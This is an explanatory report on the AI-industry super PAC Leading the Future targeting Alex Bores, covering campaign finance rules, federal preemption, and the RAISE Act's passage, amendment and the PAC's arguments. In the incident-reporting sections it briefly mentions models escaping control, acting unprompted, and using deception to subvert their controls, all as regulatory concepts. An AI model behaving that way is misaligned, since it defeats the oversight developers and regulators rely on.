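# Why Leading the Future Chose RAISE Act Author Alex Bores as Its First Target

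## The super PAC, the candidate and the open seat

On 17 November 2025 Leading the Future, a network of political committees with money from AI investors and executives, named Alex Bores as the first candidate it would try to defeat in the 2026 US elections. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was running for Congress in Manhattan. He had written the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), a state bill on safety disclosure by the largest AI developers. The legislature had passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), a reprint of CNBC's story on the announcement.

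Bores had a day's warning. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) recalls learning by phone on 16 November that the group had promised to spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later, he writes, the group put the figure at $10 million or more.

### What a super PAC may and may not do

A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections. Under federal law, an ordinary PAC may accept up to $5,000 a year from one person and give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts, but it may not give anything to a candidate.

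The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces super PACs to two 2010 court rulings. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to use their own treasuries for independent expenditures, which openly call for a federal candidate's election or defeat and are not coordinated with any candidate or party. The Court reasoned that such spending creates no risk of a corrupt bargain because no candidate has arranged it. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court concluded that the government therefore has no anticorruption reason to limit contributions to groups that make only independent expenditures. That ruling led to super PACs, which may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign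 nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations as exceptions.

The super PAC system depends on the rule against coordination with candidates. If a group makes an advertisement in consultation with a candidate, or at the candidate's suggestion, the law treats the cost as a contribution to that candidate, which a super PAC may not make. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that in practice the two sides may not discuss certain matters of strategy and timing. One exception is door-to-door canvassing, which an FEC opinion lets outside groups coordinate with campaigns. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, complained in court that the public can no longer see how much help candidates get this way.

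None of this does much to hinder a group trying to defeat a candidate. Leading the Future could run advertisements against Bores without endorsing or speaking to any of his opponents.

Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the FEC. Section 501(c)(4) nonprofits may also spend on politics, but they generally do not have to name their donors publicly. Both sides in the fight over Bores used both kinds of organisation, so public filings cover only part of the money.

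### Preemption

Leading the Future's main policy goal was a single national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. The legal means is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which gives federal law priority when the two conflict.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces state rules. It is implied when judges infer that intention from the law's structure and purpose, for instance because federal regulation fills the whole field, nobody could obey both sets of rules, or the state rule obstructs Congress's goals. Supporters of broad preemption usually argue for uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can try different policies and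 are closer to their voters. AI companies that complain of a "patchwork" of state laws are making the uniformity argument.

In 2025 Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, with support from OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the Senate removed it after objections from both parties. Late in the year Congress also left preemption out of the annual defence bill, according to *Executive Order Tries to Thwart "Onerous" AI State Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A draft presidential order against state AI laws had begun to circulate on 19 November, two days after the announcement about Bores. President Trump issued the order on 11 December,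 and Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, describe it as directing federal agencies to act against such laws.

An executive order is much weaker than a statute. This one could not invalidate a state law, and, as IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* points out, it gave the Justice Department no new power to sue. The department did set up a task force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. By June, Congress had another preemption bill under consideration (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The decision on preemption was therefore still up to Congress when Manhattan's Democrats voted that month, and the winner of the seat could expect to take part in it.

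### Leading the Future

The network launched in August 2025. Its founding supporters were Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, with his wife Anna; Ron Conway, who founded the investment firm SV Angel; Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir; and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. The $25 million usually cited as the OpenAI connection came from the Brockmans rather than the company. For that reason, it can be misleading to describe the New York race, as reporters came to do, as a proxy war between OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

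Two political consultants run the network, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital strategy firm that works for Republicans, and was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York governor Andrew Cuomo. Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which Leading the Future modelled itself. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the Trump administration broadly shared the group's views on regulation but resented its ties to Democratic operatives.

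Leading the Future's network has separate groups for each party's races. Think Big works in Democratic races and paid for the campaign against Bores, while American Mission works in Republican ones. Citation Needed, a site that tracks political money from technology companies, describes American Mission's main method as pushing for federal rules that would override stronger state ones. The network also has nonprofit arms for issue advertising and policy work.

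In a press release carried by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the founders promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and also "those who support that agenda". With the last phrase, they warned individual politicians three months before the group named one. They said work would begin in 2025 in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, where they planned to find and promote friendly candidates. Most of the group's effort went into such support. CNBC later counted 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed, and mentioned one, Bores, whom it had opposed.

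Reported totals for the network's money vary by date and by whether they count commitments or receipts. The $100 million in most early reports was the total of commitments. Wright checked the FEC records for an early 2026 CNN report, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, and found that the network had received a little over half that amount. Later figures come from two Axios reports on the quarterly filings, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

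| Date | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million | Commitments at launch, by the group's own account | Georgia CEO |
| July to December 2025 | More than $50 million | Money received: $25 million from the Brockmans, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, and smaller sums | Wright |
| January to March 2026 | $25 million | Money received, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | Axios |
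| End of March 2026 | About $51 million | Cash in hand | Axios |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | Total raised to date with affiliates, by the group's own account | Axios |
| End of June 2026 | $31.5 million | Cash in hand, after transfers of $20 million to affiliates that quarter | Axios |

The main super PAC had received somewhat more than $75 million by the end of March 2026, well short of the $140 million that the group announced two weeks later. Gifts made directly to affiliates, including nonprofits that do not have to name their donors, could account for the gap, as could unpaid pledges. The public record does not show which. Think Big received $15 million from the parent committee in the first half of 2026.

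Leading the Future had threatened to spend at least $10 million against Bores. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put its spending against him at $8 million by the end of the race.

### Alex Bores

Bores was born in Manhattan in 1990. He studied industrial relations and economics at Cornell University and later earned a master's in computer science at Georgia Tech, specialising in machine learning. In 2014 he joined Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for companies, armed forces and government agencies, and he held jobs there from data scientist to lead for US government work. He left in 2019 and says he quit over the company's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. He then worked at two smaller technology companies, and in November 2022 voters on the Upper East Side elected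 him to the State Assembly.

This background is unusual for a state legislator, and both sides used it. On the day of the announcement, Bores cited his degree, his two patents and his nearly ten years in the industry, and suggested that the group's backers feared regulation by someone who understood their business. Leading the Future's affiliate attacked him for his years at Palantir. In one television advertisement, it told Manhattan voters that ICE was "powered by Bores' tech", even though a founder of Palantir was among the network's supporters. Wright reported that Bores called this hypocrisy.

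Bores made AI one of his main subjects in the Assembly, where he sponsored the RAISE Act. Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the State Senate. In October 2025, four months after the bill passed, Bores entered the race for Congress. He planned to continue the same work there, telling NOTUS in *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that he wanted further rules for AI development, chatbots and data centres.

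### The seat and the field

New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12) covers central Manhattan. The seat was open because its Democratic representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. The district is so heavily Democratic that whoever wins the party's primary can expect to win in November. On primary night, more than four months before the general election, the winner already spoke of the AI companies' interest in "who won this congressional seat".

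New York's primaries are closed, so only a party's registered members can vote in them, and a candidate can win without a majority. In a crowded field, 39 per cent was enough. Anyone who wanted to keep Bores out of Congress therefore had to persuade Manhattan Democrats by June. That job went to Think Big, the network's Democratic affiliate, which was awkward because several of the network's best-known backers had given large sums to Donald Trump.

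Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support sitting members of Congress, who nearly always win. The NY-12 race departed from this pattern because the seat was open, with no incumbent as a safe choice.

Bores had three main rivals:

- Micah Lasher, also a member of the State Assembly, had a long career in New York politics and Nadler's support. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind him.
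- Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, was running for office for the first time.
- George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican known for his attacks on Trump, was also a first-time candidate.

Leading the Future made no large effort on behalf of any of them. Bores, however, soon had outside help from Public First, a rival network that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. It is led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm. By 19 February 2026, the campaign against Bores had cost $1.1 million, and Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). This support gave his opponents a new line of attack. At a debate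 on 4 June, Lasher suggested within moments that Bores would be beholden to the technology money on his side, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The New York legislature passes the RAISE Act. |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches with more than $100 million in commitments. |
| October 2025 | Bores enters the race for NY-12. |
| 17 November 2025 | Leading the Future names Bores as its first target. |
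| Early December 2025 | The group raises its pledge against him to at least $10 million, by Bores's account. |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump issues his executive order against state AI laws. |
| Later in December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with agreed changes. |
| February 2026 | Public First's Democratic arm begins spending for Bores. |
| 23 June 2026 | Lasher wins the Democratic primary and Bores comes second. |

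## What the RAISE Act required, as passed and as signed

When Leading the Future named Bores, Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the RAISE Act, which was later amended. She signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers replace almost all of its text with language close to SB 53, a California law on safety disclosure by developers of the most advanced AI models. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it on 29 September.

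### The bill as passed

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied only to "large developers", companies that had trained a "frontier model" and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

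The test did not depend on revenue, so the bill could cover a company that trains powerful models before it sells anything. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* names Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's start-up, as a likely example. The bill also covered cheaper models made by distillation if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. According to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the drafters had in mind companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way.

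The bill dealt with catastrophes and left everyday harms from AI to other laws. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come about in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
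- through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence).

When someone else used a model to do the damage, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented it.

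Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity and its testing, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, which could both ask to see almost all of the redacted text. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and review the protocol every year.

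The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, even if no one had yet been harmed. Incidents included critical harm and four kinds of warning sign, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk: a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use.

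The most disputed clause barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for development, testing and legal compliance, so the clause covered more than public release. Bores defended it with a comparison to tobacco companies, which kept selling cigarettes they knew caused cancer. WSHU's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025) reported that industry lobbyists called the clause vague and warned that it could stifle innovation. They had a point about vagueness, because the bill never defined an "unreasonable" risk. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable", though he added that many laws have this problem.

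Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, which gave private citizens no right to sue. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also ask a court for an injunction, for instance to stop a release.

### What Bores had already given up

Bores had cut the bill before it passed. His original memo called for AI companies to have a safety plan, have an outside party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), which compares the versions, notes that earlier amendments had removed the outside review and the protection for employees.

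The outside review would have required developers to hire auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Bores said he dropped it after talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic because the industry refused to accept it. He said he removed the whistleblower protections because his office thought New York labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

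Bores told Transformer that he sent the leading AI companies a first draft of the bill around October 2024 and a second that December, and that some replied in detail. He said certain Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest edits and later became some of the most vocal groups spending money to defeat the bill.

### The campaign to change it

Opponents had another six months because a New York governor can leave a bill with the legislature until late in the year before calling for it. The governor can then offer to sign it if lawmakers agree to a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes chapter amendments as a tool Hochul uses often.

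The technology trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, which is backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Transformer found that the network's Google ads about the act had appeared more than six million times. The network also sent New Yorkers text messages opposing the bill, according to Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills of this kind.

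Tech:NYC, New York City's technology trade group, publicly asked for the RAISE Act to adopt the text of California's SB 53 instead of being vetoed. Its president, Julie Samuels, argued that matching laws in the two states would create a national standard without waiting for Congress. Bores instead wanted SB 53 to be a first step that other states would build on.

Supporters of the bill also had money and lobbyists, though they spent less visibly. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, hired the firm OD&A, which later counted the law as a win for its client in its *Monday Morning Memo*. On 3 October Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election campaign. Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a founding backer of Leading the Future, also held fundraisers for her. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that she had kept the bill waiting to raise money from both sides.

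### The December negotiation

Hochul called up the bill on 8 December, which gave her until 19 December to decide. The next day she sent the sponsors a draft that replaced their entire text with SB 53's, nearly word for word. Bloomberg Government viewed the draft and confirmed the close match (*NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech*, 2025).

Her draft removed the bar on unsafe models and the rules on distillation. It replaced the spending test with a $500 million revenue test, gave companies 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, and limited penalties to $1 million. Lapowsky's sources said these changes went further than Tech:NYC had asked for in talks with lawmakers, where the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. They also saw little use in copying a California law that the same companies already had to obey. The main gain would have been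 that New York's attorney general could punish violations too.

Legislators took the draft as a final offer. A veto looked likely for a few days because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). On 8 December, Hochul acknowledged that President Trump's coming order against state AI laws was a factor in her decision. Trump issued the order on 11 December, during the talks.

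The two sides settled in the last week, using Hochul's draft as the base. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists what the sponsors recovered. The 72-hour deadline returned, starting when a company reasonably believed an incident had happened. Companies would have to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee the law and could write further rules, and the maximum fine for repeat violations rose to $3 million.

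The sponsors did not recover the spending test, the distillation rules or the ban on unsafe models. Gounardes later said of California's approach that "we could not get them to see our point of view on that". In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

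Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), listed the ways the law went beyond California's but left out what the sponsors had conceded.

### The three texts compared

Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment in the Senate on 8 January 2026. The amendment, *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. The California entries below are based on MultiState, Lapowsky and City & State.

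| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | All frontier developers (over 10²⁶ operations), with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | No separate rule | No separate rule |
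| Scale of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
| Safety plan | Publish and implement a protocol that would appropriately reduce risk | Publish and follow a framework describing in detail how the company handles risk | Publish and follow a framework describing its approach to risk |
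| Unsafe models | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No bar; publish a summary of risk assessments | No bar |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
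| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

Both versions set a 72-hour deadline, but they differ greatly in what companies must report. Under the amended text, a developer has to report the theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. California's law has the same loophole, and Gounardes's office had worded the original clause specifically to close it. The amended text also requires a developer to report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls outside a test, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. San Francisco Public Press (2026) therefore went too far in describing the new law as requiring reports only after people have suffered harm or huge losses.

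Under the new revenue test, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish basic information about new models and report critical incidents. But the section on the attorney general's penalties names only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to meet these duties.

In a few places the amendment is stricter than the bill it replaced. Large developers must send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also register with the new office, pay its running costs and disclose their main owners. The attorney general can fine a company for failing to follow its own published framework.

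The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though sources disagree about the date. The law firm Alston & Bird gives 19 March 2026, the 90th day after Hochul signed the act. That was correct for the original text, but an amendment changed the date. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. These dates imply that the original act, with its bar on unsafe models, was formally in force for eight days.

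New York has since begun preparing for enforcement. The state's new AI oversight office has opened registration for large developers, and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that Hochul had also raised the possibility of requiring further safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

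### Whether the super PAC moved Hochul

There is good evidence that industry pressure as a whole weakened the bill. Hochul adopted the California text that companies and Tech:NYC had asked for, and lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal (2025) said the industry's lobbying led her to temper the legislators' approach. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that during the negotiation "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community". He counted the campaign against Bores as part of that pressure, along with the advertisements and text messages.

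The evidence that Leading the Future's threat had a separate effect is much weaker. It consists mainly of timing and one anonymous source, who had seen Hochul's draft and told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The group released its first advertisement against Bores the same week as the draft, more than six months before his primary, and used it to attack the RAISE Act. Lapowsky inferred that the group might have been trying to influence the governor. Hochul was up for re-election in 2026, so she had some reason to worry that the same donors would oppose her.

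Hochul's spokesperson replied that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions", which did not address the fear of attack ads. San Francisco Public Press reported that the super PAC had itself donated to Hochul's campaign, but Dayen traced the fundraising to Conway and Tech:NYC. Conway had opposed the bill for months, and he could make his case to the governor whether or not anyone ran ads against Bores.

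Hochul also had reasons to rewrite the bill that were unrelated to the super PAC. SB 53 gave her a ready-made text that another Democratic governor had signed, and the Trump administration was preparing to challenge state laws. In early October, more than a month before Leading the Future named Bores, insiders told Transformer they feared she would weaken the bill under industry pressure. After the advertisements began, she moved back towards the sponsors' position, restoring the 72-hour deadline and accepting a regulator that California's law does not have.

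## The reasons Leading the Future gave, tested against the bill

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, gave their reasons for opposing Bores on 17 November 2025, before Hochul had sent the sponsors her rewrite of the bill. They were therefore criticizing the version the legislature had passed in June, which barred unsafe models and set penalties of up to $30 million.

In the statement, which Newsio reprinted from CNBC, the two men called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and let China win the race for AI leadership. They said such bills threaten competitiveness, limit economic growth, leave users exposed to "foreign influence and manipulation" and undermine national security. They accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country.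 They wanted "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework" instead, which they said would create jobs and protect users.

None of the passages CNBC quoted mentions a clause of the bill, so the best arguments for the charges have to come from trade groups, lawyers who compared the bill with California's law, and, in places, the bill's own wording.

### A patchwork of state laws

A company that trains one model and sells it across the country cannot easily make a separate version for New York, so it tends to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. New York's legislators can therefore end up setting policy for people in other states who cannot vote for them. The bill covered any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, which in practice meant almost every major commercial model.

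By November the bill also differed from California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed seven weeks earlier. The New York bill covered developers based on their spending on computing, while SB 53 used revenue, so a company could have fallen under one and not the other. The New York bill also barred the release of unsafe models, which SB 53 did not. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* concluded that the unamended bill raised the prospect of "meaningfully different compliance regimes on opposite coasts".

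Bores accepted part of this argument. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone*, given shortly before the group named him, he agreed that the patchwork was a real problem and that a federal bill would be the best solution for many issues. "If 50 states have 50 different rules forever, that is not good," he said. But he argued that states move faster. By his count, Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 and New York passed 774, and New York regularly lets laws expire or rewrites them. He said states could try out rules for AI, the bad ones would disappear, and Congress could adopt the best. He would count it a failure, he said, if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

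The case for one national standard is strong when one is on offer, but none was in November 2025. In practice, New York was choosing between a state rule and no binding rule. The moratorium that the Senate had rejected that summer would have blocked state laws for ten years without replacing them with federal safety rules. Gounardes and Bores called that approach "abdication" in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*. In June 2026, federal rules for frontier models were still only a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan.

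The patchwork charge therefore holds against the parts of the bill that departed from California's law. It is a much weaker objection to state laws in general, because states with nearly identical laws give companies nearly identical duties. The industry's lobbyists themselves won changes by arguing that state bills should be uniform, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). When Hochul signed, Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The amended law also left room for a federal standard, because New York's new AI office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

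Moffatt and Vlasto's other two adjectives are less well supported. "Uninformed" is hard to defend because Bores trained in computer science and sent two drafts to AI companies for comment. He told Tech Brew that he received more edits from industry after he published the bill in March 2025, and he amended it in May and June.

"Bureaucratic" is fairer, since the bill required written protocols, annual reviews and test records that a developer had to keep for five years after retiring a model. Hochul removed prohibitions from the bill, but the version she signed is more bureaucratic. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the original did not require transparency reports or a register of developers, and that its safety protocol was less prescriptive about governance than the framework that replaced it.

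### Competitiveness and jobs

The AI Alliance, an association that speaks for open-source AI developers, made a more specific case against the bill than Leading the Future did. In its letter, it objected that New York would hold developers liable for later uses they cannot control, and would decide whom to regulate by an outdated measure, the number of computing operations used in training. It also warned that talent and investment would go elsewhere.

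The worry about later uses is most serious for open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back or see what people do with them. The New York State Senate's text counted making a model available for modification or copying as deployment, and it required developers to test whether modifying the model could raise the risk of critical harm. A cautious lawyer might well have advised a company not to publish a powerful model's weights.

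On liability, though, the bill was narrower than the AI Alliance suggested. It let a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, and it excluded misuse that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented. The number of operations alone did not determine whether the bill covered a developer, because the developer also had to have spent more than $100 million on computing. This excluded nearly every start-up. One that distilled a single model for $6 million would not have counted as a large developer, even though its model would have counted as a frontier model.

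The competitiveness charge has real substance when applied to the bill's ban on unsafe models. The bill did not define "unreasonable" risk, so a company could not predict when the attorney general might ask a court to stop a release. If billions of dollars depended on a launch, a delay of a few months could cost the company far more than the maximum fine. Bores said in a CNBC explainer that opponents had pushed back fiercely on this clause. A company that feared it might have withheld a model from New York or launched it there later than elsewhere.

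The claim about jobs is harder to support. In the quoted passages, Moffatt and Vlasto put no number on the jobs or growth at stake. The bill also gave developers little reason to leave the state, because a company that moved its engineers from Manhattan to New Jersey would still have been covered as long as its model operated in New York. The bill threatened to make releases by a handful of very large companies slower and less open, which is a real drawback but much less serious than a general loss of American competitiveness.

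### China, foreign influence and national security

The charge about China depends on the one about competitiveness. If state laws slow American developers and nobody slows Chinese ones, China gains. President Trump made the same argument the week of the announcement, writing that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Leading the Future repeated the charge through its spokesman Jesse Hunt, who told NOTUS that groups wanting to "open the door for China" would put the economy, children and communities "at risk of exploitation".

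The bill gives this some support, since its $100 million test could have exempted a Chinese developer that trains cheaply while covering its American rivals. The drafters had written the distillation rule with such companies in mind, but it did not fully close the gap, because no duty applied until a company had spent more than $100 million in total. But a Chinese company above that figure would have had the same duties as an American one for any model it offered in New York.

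How much the bill would have slowed anyone depends again on the release bar. Writing a safety plan and reporting incidents takes staff time, but those tasks seem unlikely to make an American company lose its lead. In a letter of 26 November, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, described SB 53, which has the same core duties, as protecting the public "without slowing innovation" and said leading AI companies agreed with the direction (Matsui 2025). Late in 2025 Trump also allowed Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China, which NOTUS listed among the AI industry's wins without connecting Leading the Future to the decision. Better chips would help Chinese developers far more directly than a disclosure law in one American state would.

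Moffatt and Vlasto did not explain how the bill would expose users to foreign influence. The most sensible reading is that Americans would turn to Chinese chatbots if American ones fell behind, and that those chatbots might spread propaganda or collect data. That could happen, but only if the slowdown were large enough to make people switch. The bill did not address what a model may tell its users, so it did not weaken any existing protection against manipulation.

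The text of the bill weighs against Leading the Future's national security objection. The bill required developers to describe how they would protect their models from unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors", a phrase that would cover foreign intelligence services. The duty to report stolen model weights and the focus on biological and nuclear weapons also served national security.

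In the same month as the announcement, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out a large cyberattack with little human involvement. Bores told CNBC, "Shockingly, they didn't have to disclose that." But he may have overstated what his bill would have changed. Under the bill, misuse of a model counted as a safety incident only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Anthropic could have disputed that the attack met that standard, though a company that was unsure would have had good reason to report it.

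A critic could still argue more narrowly that the bill created a security risk by entitling two state agencies to see nearly unredacted plans for protecting each developer's models, which would interest a foreign spy. Leading the Future does not appear to have argued this, and the risk would have to be weighed against the security the bill required at the companies, where the models themselves are. The charges about foreign influence and national security have the least support in the bill's text of any in the statement.

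### "Ideological and politically motivated"

Bores did use the bill in his campaign. He told Tech Brew that AI policy helped him stand out from rivals who would vote much as he would on most issues. But he had sent AI companies a first draft in 2024, before Jerry Nadler announced his retirement in September 2025, so he is very unlikely to have written the bill to win Nadler's seat.

Party politics does not explain the choice of Bores either. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists a Republican, Tony Palumbo, among the bill's Senate sponsors, and both houses passed it by wide margins.

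"Ideological" could mean, more specifically, that the bill rested on a disputed belief about catastrophic AI. It did, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act as signed rest on the same belief, since both deal with models that could help kill dozens of people or escape their developers' control. Anyone who objects to that belief would have to object to those laws too.

Bores made a similar accusation in return, telling CNBC that the super PAC's backers "don't want there to be any regulation whatsoever". The group's later endorsements do not support this. In May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation, for reasons including privacy, security, jobs and the environment, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The group opposed only some AI regulation, and its November statement was not precise enough to show which.

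### The "outlier" and the "doomers"

By early 2026 Vlasto was making a more personal argument. In a Politico Magazine article reposted by INR Forum, *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, he said the first advertisement aimed to frame Bores as an "outlier" outside a reasonable bipartisan coalition on AI. "When you look under the hood," he said, "you see he is part of this 'doomer' ecosystem."

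"Doomer" is a dismissive word for people who think advanced AI could cause catastrophe. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had used it against supporters of stricter rules. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Leading the Future would mostly agree with his positions. The ecosystem Vlasto meant is associated with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to decide how charitable money can do the most good. Some of them concluded that unchecked AI could threaten human survival, and they funded AI safety research and advocacy. The movement's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores included a picture of Bankman-Fried.

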